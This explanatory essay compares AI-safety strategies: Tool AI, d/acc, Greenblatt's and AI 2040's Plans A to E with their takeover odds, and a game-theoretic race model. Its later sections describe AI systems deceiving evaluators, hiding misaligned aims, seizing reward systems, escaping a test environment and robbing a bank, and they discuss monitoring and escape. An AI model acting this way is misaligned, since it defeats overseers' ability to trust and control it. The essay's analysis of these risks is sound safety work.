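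If Aguirre is right on both points, humanity has a very good reason to prefer tools. A company has less reason to, because it would keep the profits from a successful agent but suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

### The commercial pull towards agents

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a team of ten. A tool that makes each of them 25 per cent faster lets eight people do the same work, which saves $200,000. An agent that does the work of nine, with the tenth supervising, saves $900,000. AI companies know that the firm will pay up to four and a half times as much for the agent as for the tool, if the agent is reliable.

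By 2026, agents were ordinary commercial products, especially in software development. A government that wanted the Tool AI future would therefore have to restrict products that businesses were already paying for. This is harder than keeping a new product off the market, because customers will object as well as sellers.

An author can avoid the problem by changing the starting conditions. *AI in 2035*, another hopeful scenario, assumes that agents will not become useful for general commercial work for about ten years, so nobody in it has to turn down a profitable product. It calls its assumptions mild, but this one already looks doubtful, and a policymaker cannot make it true.

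In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre argues for measures that could work against the pull: legal liability, limits on access, guardrails imposed from outside the companies, and international cooperation.

Liability adds the expected cost of damage to the firm's calculation. In the example above, the agent is worth $700,000 a year more than the tool. If the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, and the firm had to pay for all of it, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, so the firm would still choose the agent. The tool would become the better choice only if the chance exceeded 7 in 1,000. Liability could therefore discourage agents that fail fairly often, but it does much less to prevent rare disasters, particularly those that cost more than the firm is worth. Courts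 and legislators still have a reason to impose it, because injured people will demand compensation.

Limits on access are technically hard to enforce because a language model that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody writes a program that carries out its answers and feeds the results back to it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for this and cut off customers who do it, though it would lose the income. Nobody can prevent this use if the model's weights are public.

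International cooperation would also be harder to check than in Plan A. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the chips in a data centre, but can't use them to tell whether the finished model will advise people or act for them. Governments could limit the size of training runs instead, but that would also hold back large, useful tools.

The pull towards building agents may weaken somewhat without government action. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that agents are only a small part of what developers could build, and that they can build tools to help groups reason and reach agreements without waiting for AGI. Developers who like this idea have plenty to work on, but the idea doesn't make agents less profitable.

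In Augmented Growth, one of the five futures in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, people stay involved in most tasks. This could happen because agents kept making expensive mistakes or because customers wanted a person to be responsible. It would look much like the Tool AI pathway for a few years, but it would last only until agents improved.

Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised a reader of the launch post, because only one of 39 people in the reader's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. The reader conceded that the survey question implied a permanent ban. One of the scenario's authors replied that most people seemed to see Tool AI as an interim solution that would let society develop AGI later, when it was better prepared.

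That makes the pathway easier to support but adds another decision, since someone has to judge when society is ready. In the meantime, the temptation to build agents would probably grow. Tools that help people write software and design experiments would also help them build agents, so the rules would get easier to break every year. The Tool AI scenario therefore depends on very optimistic assumptions about decisions. Legislators have to restrict a profitable product and keep restricting it while the reward for allowing it increases.

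### Batteries, vaccines and open science

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) compares the kind of defence he wants to that of democratic Switzerland and of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where people long lived outside state control. He contrasts both with feudal lords in their castles. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. He also mentions cryptographic proofs for government identity documents, which would let someone prove they are over 18, for example, without revealing their name or date of birth.

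In Foresight's scenario, this approach spreads through science, government and infrastructure. The reader who questioned the Tool AI survey also examined several parts of the d/acc scenario.

| Field | What happens in the scenario | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Local solar and battery systems earn money from the grid and disconnect from it during a blackout | Batteries cost far too much to store several days' supply |
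| Small nuclear reactors | They become one of the new sources of income for local power | They may suit isolated places such as parts of Alaska, but will struggle to compete elsewhere |
| Food | Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture | Growing crops under artificial light is inefficient and expensive |
| Science | Researchers divide their careers between universities, prediction markets, open-source projects and business | Most scientists would rather specialise |

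The electricity part gives the clearest sequence of events. Equipment gets cheaper, and owners find new ways to earn money from it, such as storing cheap power and selling it when prices rise. The most successful projects stay connected to the grid and sell it services, which pays for further growth. The region ends up with many local systems that can keep running when the central grid fails.

Households, cooperatives and local companies make these decisions because doing so is profitable. Regulators have to let small producers sell to the grid, which is a fairly modest demand. This part of the scenario is closer to a pragmatic scenario than anything in the Tool AI pathway, since nobody has to act against their own interests.

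But profit and protection don't always go together. A battery owner makes the most money by selling stored power during the evening peak, but then the battery is empty if the grid fails an hour later. Keeping it full for a rare emergency earns nothing. Markets would therefore supply some protection, but somebody would have to pay for the rest. The authors admit that wealthy communities could afford several days of backup while poorer regions stayed vulnerable.

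### What keeps defence ahead of attack

Some technologies help defenders almost exclusively. Clean indoor air makes it harder for a disease to spread, whether natural or deliberately released, and is of little use to an attacker. If all technologies were like this, d/acc would need only funding and time.

Many technologies are harder to classify. A newsletter essay also called *d/acc* gives the example of nuclear power, which reduces carbon emissions but produces radioactive waste and can help weapons spread. Whether speeding it up is defensive depends on how climate change is weighed against nuclear risks, and reasonable people disagree about that. The essay mentions prediction markets and systematic risk analysis as possible ways to settle such cases. These could improve estimates of the risks, but people would still have to decide which risk matters more.

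In a separate project, the Foresight Institute used the AI model Claude to score ideas about the future on four d/acc criteria, each worth up to five points. The criteria are whether an idea spreads decision-making power, reduces single points of failure or control, protects against attacks and concentrations of power, and speeds up defence more than attack. Adding up the points can hide a low score on the last criterion, which is the most important. A powerful open-weight model might score 5, 5, 3 and 0, for a total of 13, while an air filter might score 1, 2, 4 and 5, for a total of 12. The model would then rank above the air filter even though it helps attackers more than defenders.

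When AI can find software flaws, defenders stay ahead of attackers only if they get it first. A software company can use the AI to repair a product, but a hospital may take months to install the repair, and criminals with the same AI can attack the hospital straight away. Giving defenders a head start requires someone to hold the model back and choose who receives it early, which is the kind of central control that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

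The d/acc scenario assumes that protective technology will spread quickly enough. Two other sets of scenarios describe what could happen if it does not. In Decentralised Mayhem, criminals use open models for mass hacking. In one of the GO-Science futures, AI is widely available and the harm is hard to contain, despite security measures.

Preventing concentration is difficult because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so small groups mostly depend on the models those companies decide to publish. A town with its own batteries can get through a blackout, but it still has no say over what a frontier developer trains next. A government could fund public computing power or force the companies to share access, but it might prefer to keep a few national champions that it can influence.

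Switzerland is a better example than it first appears, because its defence is partly organised by the central government. The country has conscription, and its shelters are spread across the country because federal law has long required shelter places for residents. The local protections of d/acc may also depend on national rules and taxes. National politicians would at least have a motive to adopt them, since voters notice blackouts and epidemics.

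### Combining the two

In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers discusses how the two pathways could be combined. They fit together well in some areas. For example, cleaner air and better vaccines would be useful in a tool AI world, and narrow AI could help researchers achieve both.

The two scenarios conflict over open-weight models. The Tool AI pathway needs someone who can stop users from turning tools into agents, while d/acc favours technology that no single company or government controls. A compromise would be to publish narrow tools and restrict general ones, but even a narrow tool can be dangerous, since a model that helps design vaccines might also help someone design a pathogen. So an authority would have to examine each tool before its release, and d/acc supporters would have to trust it with a good deal of power.

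## Plans for companies and governments with limited will to slow down

AI 2040's Plan A and the Tool AI pathway both need governments to ban something profitable for years. If governments refuse, people who worry about misaligned AI still have to decide what to work on. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possible situations by political will, meaning how much a government or a company's leadership will sacrifice to reduce risk. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, an American non-profit that works on ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. He later co-wrote AI 2040, whose Plans A to D are similar but not identical to his.

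### From ten years to none

| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | One to three years | Do focused safety work during a lead that the government secures |
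| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months, which is its lead | Work on misalignment, then make a fast and rather makeshift handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside the company | No reserved time, and little computing power | Get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a handoff that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will |

In a handoff, people let AI systems take over the work of making later AI systems safe. Under Greenblatt's Plans C and D, the handoff happens early because people don't have time to finish this work themselves. They can leave aligning a superintelligence for later, but they need a model of roughly expert ability that does the safety work honestly. If they misjudge the model, they end up like OpenBrain in AI 2027's race ending, where Agent-4 designs its own successor.

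Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under his Plan A and 75 per cent under his Plan E. There are no past cases from which to calculate such figures, so they mainly show how much he thinks political will matters.

He nevertheless thinks people should put most of their effort into his Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies make the important decisions. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose his Plan D situation has a 40 per cent chance of arising, and better safety techniques would cut the takeover risk in it from 50 to 45 per cent. That lowers the overall risk by 2 percentage points. If his Plan A situation has a 5 per cent chance, and better preparation would cut its risk from 7 to 4 per cent, the overall risk falls by only 0.15 points. (All of these numbers except the 7 are invented.)

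But people can also try to make the better situation more likely. Using the same numbers, each percentage point of probability shifted from Greenblatt's Plan D to his Plan A lowers the overall risk by about 0.4 points, so a campaign that shifted five points would do as much good as the better techniques. His advice therefore suits people who can improve safety techniques more easily than they can change what governments do. That describes most safety researchers, but perhaps not senators.

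### Ten people and a small budget

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris had already described a situation much like Plan D in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines an AI company that says it cares about the risks of AI but does not take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. They can't stop the company from racing, and they keep their jobs only as long as putting up with them is easier than firing them.

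Shlegeris contrasts this with the standard people usually have in mind when they discuss proving that an AI system is safe. He takes that standard to mean less than a 1 per cent chance that the company's AI escapes in its first year of use, and less than 5 per cent even if the AI tries quite hard to get around the safety measures. He doubts that developers under competitive pressure will hold themselves to it, since even a fairly responsible company may be in too much of a hurry.

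The ten can still gather evidence that the company's models are dangerous, put safety measures in place, and try to produce a model that people could trust with a handoff. These measures have to use few resources and stay out of other people's way. For example, the ten could run a program that reads what the company's AI agents did overnight and flags anything suspicious. If they instead made every researcher ask permission before starting an agent, their colleagues would complain and the company would drop the rule.

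Several readers of *Ten people on the inside* thought even this was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful safety measure affects someone else's work, because somebody always has to supply information or change a working system. The same reader thought checking agents' work after the fact might be manageable.

They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's total. If the company employs about 1,000 researchers, the ten would get 1 per cent by headcount. One reader argued for more than 1 per cent because the company might approve some of their requests for other reasons, such as using a model to forecast. The reader with experience at Google guessed 0.3 per cent because the company would value the team's work less than other research, but still thought the team could do something useful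 with it.

A harder problem is that the company might keep the ten away from its most dangerous work. One reader suggested that once AI systems can do most of the research, a handful of trusted people could run a secret project without the rest of the staff. A monitoring program cannot help if the people running it do not know the project exists. The company might also decide that employees who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

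Most people who worry about these risks will probably work outside the company, but they could still help. If one careless company is well ahead, Shlegeris suggests that more careful rivals should do safety research that the leader can easily adopt, even if this makes their own products somewhat less safe. If several companies are about equally advanced and only some are careless, the concerned employees of a careless company should focus on preventing it from causing a disaster and leave general research to people elsewhere.

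There may be more than ten such people. According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 that asked the American government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI research. The letter is good evidence that staff are concerned, but weaker evidence that they could change a company from within, because it asked the government to act and signing it used none of their employers' computing power.

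### A pause that does not last

AI 2040's Plan C assumes more will to slow down than this. The leading company is prepared to do so, and the president wants to regulate AI. The outcome is still poor because of a series of decisions that each seem fairly reasonable to the people who make them.

In Hamamoto's account of the story, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let countries like them run their own frontier projects. China is willing to negotiate but insists on checking American compliance itself. The United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and the talks fail.

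In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that the talks fail for this reason in AI 2040's Plans B, C and D. An American president would have an ordinary motive to refuse, since inspectors might learn how the most advanced models work.

The leading American company is about to fully automate AI research, but it reluctantly pauses. Its American competitors use the time to catch up, and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they could devote 20 per cent of their computing power to safety research and still stay comfortably ahead of China. This ends the pause, and AI systems go back to building better AI systems.

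The companies' offer may set them back more than it seems to. Suppose a full-speed race would take 12 months. If the pace of research is proportional to computing power, giving up a fifth of the chips stretches the race to 15 months. If it is proportional to the square root of computing power, the race takes about 13.4 months. A company with a three-month lead would lose between about half and all of that lead. The offer also gives safety researchers more chips but little time to think about what they find.

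From there, AI 2040 refers readers to AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain gets an aligned model after about three months. The authors are less hopeful than this ending suggests. They call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because they expect the safety teams to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

### Regulating everyone at home

Plan C requires the leading company to slow down alone for at least one month, and the company loses its lead partly to American rivals that do not pause. Domestic regulation could prevent this by slowing the company and its American rivals together. AI 2040 treats such regulation as a separate option, Plan C+, which requires domestic rules that slow development for at least two months. Plan C+ does not include sabotage of China, but it may include measures such as export controls.

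In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for rules of this kind, which Hamamoto summarises. The simplest is a temporary halt to improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. Another would have outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk.

A third proposal would set minimum shares of computing power for particular uses, for example 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety work that outsiders can see. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else, including research to make models more capable. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that, by some estimates, the leading companies spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development. He suggested something like 10 per cent instead. Companies could describe ordinary research as safety work, so an inspector would need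 to understand the research as well as count the chips.

One proposal would limit which models companies may use to automate research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model then could not immediately help build its successor. In AI 2040's racing scenario, AI goes through four improvements in about a year, from automating code to superintelligence. If each improvement depended on the previous one and had to come nine months after it, the sequence would take about three years. Customers could still use the new models in the meantime, which should make the rule easier for a company to accept than a halt.

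Such rules do less about a foreign rival. The president in this scenario still wants to stay ahead of China, so the slowdown can last only as long as the American lead allows. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that regulation could therefore delay development by only a few months, however serious the problems it uncovered.

### Sabotage

In AI 2040's Plan B, the United States tries to gain time by holding China back. The president announces an American-led coalition that offers its members access to frontier AI and treats countries that stay out as adversaries. The government merges the leading American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project under the president's ultimate control. Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is following its own rules, but get no satisfactory answer.

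In AI 2040, the United States and China begin with cyberattacks and go on to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems that people do not yet trust and escalating towards war. Each country attacks because it fears that the other will get there first, and the scenario portrays neither as the villain.

AI 2040 argues that a well-executed Plan B might buy a longer slowdown than Plan C. It also says that a government could easily adopt the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which would combine the dangers of a race with earlier conflict and more power for the president. This seems quite likely, because sabotage promises an advantage over China, while slowing down means giving some of that advantage back. Fear of China would also reduce caution about AI. Shlegeris describes an extreme case in which a developer at war is indifferent between an AI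 takeover and an enemy victory, and would therefore accept very large risks to win.

### Racing by default

In AI 2040's Plan D, the president promises light regulation to encourage innovation, and the companies race at nearly full speed while spending at least 1 per cent of their resources on safety. They publish long documents about their models, brief officials and outside auditors, and describe their conduct as responsible. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that the D can stand for "do nothing" or "default". Anything below 1 per cent counts as Plan E, which is worse still. If the ten employees did all of the company's safety work, the 0.3 per cent that one of Shlegeris's readers expected would fall under Plan E.

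In early 2030, AI systems can automate coding, and research on AI software goes five times as fast as it does today. By the middle of the year it goes 25 times as fast. Late in 2030, AI systems overtake the top experts, and the pace rises to 250 and then 2,000 times today's. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031, when research goes 10,000 times as fast as today. If a safety team then needed three weeks to investigate a suspicious result, the company would have replaced the model long before the team finished.

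AI 2040 calls Plan D "atrocious" and expects the companies to lose control of their AI systems. Its authors do not all agree about this danger, and one of them puts the chance of losing control at about 40 per cent. Even if the systems stayed obedient, a president or chief executive might use them to become a dictator. Other countries might also start a war once they realised that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios that the world was "currently on track for this really scary status quo".

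### The odds, and whose they are

Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to AI 2040 called "Comparing Possible Plans". The table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them from the version online in October 2026. Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over if it tried. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

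| AI 2040 plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | About 2 years with cyberattacks only, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
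| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The takeoff lengths and the chances of each outcome are Lifland's personal estimates. Each is a median across the different ways a government or company might carry out the plan, starting in early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it", which is a little higher than the odds for Plan A itself because the definition is broader.

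All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it 50 per cent, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30 each, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25.

Under Plan A, the best of the plans, safety research gets the equivalent of 100 billion H100 chips running for a year and a million years of researchers' work. Under Plan D, the worst, it gets the equivalent of 500,000 chips for a year and 200 years of work. Yet Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover is only 72 per cent under Plan A, compared with 25 per cent under Plan D. He evidently thinks that AI might be safe with very little effort or unsafe despite an immense one. If Plan A would work in every case where Plan D would, then by his estimates choosing Plan A over Plan D changes the outcome in 47 cases out of 100.

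Moving from Plan D to Plan C lengthens takeoff by only about a tenth of a year, or five weeks, but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Five weeks of extra research seems unlikely to do that much by itself. A company that is willing to pause is probably also more careful in other ways, such as in which models it trusts and how closely it watches them. If so, a law that forced a careless company to wait five weeks would achieve much less than the table suggests.

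Avoiding a takeover also does not guarantee a good result. Lifland expects a great future in only 10 of the 25 cases without an AI takeover under Plan D (40 per cent), compared with 42 of 72 under Plan A (58 per cent). Plan A's slower and more open process presumably leaves less room for a few people to use obedient AI for their own ends.

Lifland and his co-authors disagree most about the plans that allow little time. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70 per cent, Lifland and Dean at about 50 per cent, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20 per cent. For Plan D, estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Greenblatt). For Plan A, estimates of the chance of avoiding one are much closer together, at 70 to 81 per cent.

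Greenblatt is therefore the most optimistic of them about a short delay, which helps explain why he wants people to work on it. He estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan C cuts the risk of a takeover from about 45 to about 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates a drop from about 90 to about 70 per cent, so he still thinks disaster is more likely than not under Plan C. In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk under his own Plan A at 7 per cent, far below the 19 to 30 per cent that AI 2040 gives for its Plan A, so estimates for one set of plans can't be assumed to hold for the other.

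### A responsible leader

Greenblatt's Plan C and AI 2040's Plan C both need the leading company to take misalignment seriously. Shlegeris worries that too much planning for AI safety relies on a responsible developer with a substantial lead. For that assumption to hold, a careful company has to be ahead, its lead has to be long enough to matter, and it has to be willing to use that lead. If each of these had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight, or 12.5 per cent. That happens to fall within the 10 to 20 per cent that AI 2040 gives its Plan C.

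A company's caution and its lead are probably not independent, however. Safety work takes staff, chips and time, so a careful company may fall behind a careless one. Once behind, it has no lead to give up, and pausing would put it further back. The connection could also run the other way, because a company with a comfortable lead has more room to be careful, and talented researchers may prefer to work for a company they trust. Nobody can know in advance which effect will be stronger, so a plan should not assume that the leading company will be a careful one.

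A company also has to know that it is ahead. Companies keep their best results private, so a leader may think a rival is only weeks behind and decide not to risk a pause. One of Shlegeris's readers suggested that companies find ways to prove how far ahead they are without revealing how they got there, and promise in advance to give way if a rival proves a large enough lead. The same reader found it hard to imagine a company giving way to a rival it considered irresponsible, or perhaps even to one it considered responsible.

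If the leading company is three months ahead and gives up a third of that lead for safety, it gives up one month. That is the minimum for AI 2040's Plan C, but the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C is two months.

Even the whole three months might not be enough. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked why companies could not fix problems as they appeared. She gave the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that a capable misaligned model might realise that its aims differed from its developers' and hide this until it no longer had to, so there would be no incident to learn from. He also expects that developers will have to stop more than once on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design, so the delays would add up.

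The best reply is that AI systems would do most of the work. If a model thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a one-month pause gives each copy more than eight years to think, and a company could run a great many copies. Kokotajlo accepts that a huge number of fast, honest AI researchers could plausibly solve alignment, though he thinks they would still need a few years. Experiments also take time, however fast the researchers think. And the company does not know at the start of the pause whether its AI researchers are honest, so it has to spend part of the month finding out.

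## Scenarios of ordinary commercial and political decisions

Most of Greenblatt's plans require someone to sacrifice something for safety. In pragmatic scenarios, by contrast, companies and governments treat AI much as they would any other profitable technology, and nobody is reckless by their own standards. These scenarios end in anything from human extinction to decades of fairly ordinary growth.

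In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a method for writing such scenarios called nearcasting. The writer assumes that AI powerful enough to transform science arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what people would do. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Karnofsky compares this to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up.

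Karnofsky argues that if advanced AI arrives soon, people will have little time to think, so thinking in advance is especially valuable. Writers can also repeat a nearcast every few years and see how their advice changes. The name "nearcasting" comes from "nowcasting", which estimates who would win an election held today. One reader thought nearcasting did not deserve the name, because nowcasts have a record of success and nearcasts do not. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards.

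His nearcasts follow Magma, a fictional company that his colleague Ajeya Cotra invented. In his version, Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They can delay it for safety by 6 to 24 months without a rival releasing something similar. The leading company in Greenblatt's Plan C has less time than that. In Cotra's version, Magma doesn't delay.

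### A company that fixes what it can see

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra assumes that companies keep making their models more powerful, even past the point where the models could defeat humanity; that familiar training methods are enough to produce such models; and that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious steps against an AI takeover. She uses the assumptions about companies to work out what would happen without special precautions, and does not claim that they are true. She concludes that a takeover would be more likely than not under these three assumptions.

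In Cotra's story, Magma trains a model called Alex on tasks ranging from chess to business advice, and people reward it for results they like. When staff catch Alex deceiving someone, they create similar situations, penalise the deception, and test the model again on situations they had held back. Eventually no test they can devise shows any bad behaviour. AI companies were already improving their products this way in 2022, and Cotra expects this method to solve most everyday problems, such as prejudiced remarks or a model that deletes a customer's code.

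But the people who reward Alex make mistakes. If they believe something false, Alex gets more reward by agreeing than by correcting them. A medieval church training Alex, for example, would have penalised it for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. So a model that understands its training gets the most reward by doing whatever people will approve of, whether or not that is honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". More thoughtful evaluators make fewer mistakes, but Alex can still get reward by exploiting the ones that remain.

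This does limited harm in the laboratory, where Alex behaves like an employee who flatters the boss. Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research. They work too fast for people to follow, so Magma has to reward them for crude signs of success, such as rising profits. At some point Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the reward system than by doing what people want. If staff catch and penalise a premature attempt, Alex mostly learns to wait for a better opportunity.

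Cotra is not convinced by the several arguments she has heard that training might work and Alex might learn to do what people intend. She thinks it is dangerous to rely on training to produce honesty when dishonesty is predictably rewarded more. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how often real training would lead to the dishonest strategy.

Cotra also admits that the story is simplified. She expects companies to improve their models over many years, with no clear line between testing and release. In that case, companies would probably see many small failures before any model could take over. She thinks her conclusion would still hold, because companies could respond to each failure as Magma does.

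### Why nobody stops

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* follows the AI industry over several years. At first, AI systems that handle customer service give false information or unsafe advice. Companies train them to behave better, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later, AI systems do much of scientific research, and the problems get worse. Some systems fake data to make a new algorithm look good, and others break into bank accounts when told to make money. Companies again train the systems to behave better, and the incidents again become rarer.

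A worried employee then argues with a colleague about whether to build a model ten times as large. The employee's requests get smaller, but the colleague refuses them all.

| The employee's request | The colleague's answer |
|---|---|
| Wait until the company can show that the risk is low | A less cautious company would go ahead |
| Ask the government to regulate every company | Other countries would catch up |
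| Protect the code from foreign spies | Stronger security would take too much time |
| Spend more on speculative safety research | The company needs the resources to stay ahead |

The first two answers would worry any manager, but the last is weak. If progress were proportional to staff, moving 1 per cent of a company's researchers to safety would slow the company by less than four days a year. Not all real managers are as stubborn as this one, since Cotra knew people at AI companies who were already working on safer training in 2022.

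The colleague also has a chart on which the number of incidents falls as the models get more powerful. The employee answers that the models may only be getting better at not being caught. The chart cannot show whether that is true. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the models are hiding something. If incidents would become rarer either way, the manager's estimate should still be 20 per cent after seeing the chart. To learn more, the company needs a test that an honest model and a deceptive one would probably answer differently.

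Later in the story, researchers get better at reading the internals of AI systems. The readings often suggest that the systems want power and take it only when nobody can detect them. Other researchers dispute this, and some claim to have shown that the systems are safe. AI systems then rob a bank with the help of the AI systems that run its security. By the time many people demand a halt, AI systems are helping to run companies and armies. Developers also greatly improve each suspect system before anyone has diagnosed it.

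Karnofsky admits that his argument is not "anywhere near watertight". He suggests solutions that do not require unusually brave managers. Researchers could make safety measures cheap enough that the colleague has little reason to refuse them. Governments could enforce the same standards on all companies, as they do with air pollution, so that a careful company would not fall behind.

### The price of a delay

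The colleague's main argument, that a rival will go ahead anyway, can be modeled mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

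A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. A team gains a lot by cutting corners when µ is small, but skill usually decides the race when µ is large.

Suppose two companies compete, with µ = 1 and *e* = 0.8, and neither knows how skilled either of them is. Both have a safety level of 0.8. One considers a delay for extra tests, which would raise its safety level to 0.9 and lower its chance of winning from 50 to 40.5 per cent. The value of each choice, if the rival does not delay, is:

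- No delay: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48
- Delay: 0.405 × 0.9 + 0.595 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.46

So the company goes ahead. It would also go ahead if the rival delayed, since going ahead would then be worth about 0.55 and delaying 0.54. Yet if both delayed, each would get 0.54 instead of 0.48, and the chance of disaster would fall from 20 to 10 per cent.

The two companies will not stay at 0.8 either, because each can gain by cutting safety a little more. They stop when neither can gain by changing its own safety level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. For *n* companies that do not know anyone's skill, Armstrong and colleagues show that this happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Here *s* is 1/(0.8 × 2) = 0.625, so the chance of disaster is 37.5 per cent. If *e* were 0.5, both companies would take full precautions, because each would mind a careful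 rival winning much less.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, keeping *e* at 0.8. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

| What each company knows | µ = 1, two companies | µ = 1, five companies | µ = 8, two companies | µ = 8, five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 37.5% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 63% | 80% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
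| Everyone's skill | 59% | 79% | 10% | 22% |

More rivals usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each company knows only its own skill level. Then only weak companies take risks, and a weak company can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five companies than with two.

Companies are safest when none of them knows any company's skill, even its own. If everyone's skill is public, the leader takes less care over safety when the runner-up is close behind, and with more companies there is usually a close runner-up. But when skimping on safety matters more than skill, it can be slightly safer for everyone's skill to be public than for each company to know only its own, as in the first two columns.

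This complicates the suggestion that companies prove to one another how far ahead they are. In this example, a company that learns it leads by 0.8 or more can take full precautions, because the runner-up has nothing to gain by chasing it. If the lead turns out to be 0.1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.125. AI 2040's Plan A also makes research public, but its limits on capability stop companies from using what they learn to race.

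In the model, both companies want a joint delay but neither will delay alone, which makes the problem look like a failure to coordinate. Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, disagrees, and the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* includes a discussion of why the race to AGI "isn't a coordination failure". Companies that see little danger gain little from an agreement. If both thought a delay would raise their safety level only from 0.99 to 0.995, each would gain 0.003 from a joint delay, and lost revenue could easily outweigh that.

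The model also assumes that companies know how safe their AI is and that full precautions always work. Magma's managers might mistakenly believe their safety level was close to 1. Preventing the race would then give them more time, but they would still need a reason to use it.

### Getting by on luck

Karnofsky has also described how careless decisions could end well. He thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover even if the groups working on the danger hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Companies might adopt useful precautions for ordinary reasons, such as testing a model thoroughly because they fear lawsuits.

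In that case, safe AI systems could greatly outnumber dangerous ones. They could do safety research, repair the software flaws that a dangerous system would exploit, or produce a demonstration of danger that finally persuades governments to act. Karnofsky expects society to handle all this badly and leave many good ideas unused, but he does not think this always leads to catastrophe.

He considers three main objections: AI might pass human ability too quickly, even human-level AI might be hard to build without dangerous goals, and a few dangerous systems might beat many safe ones. He gives each less than a 50 per cent chance of being right. But if each had a 40 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be about 78 per cent.

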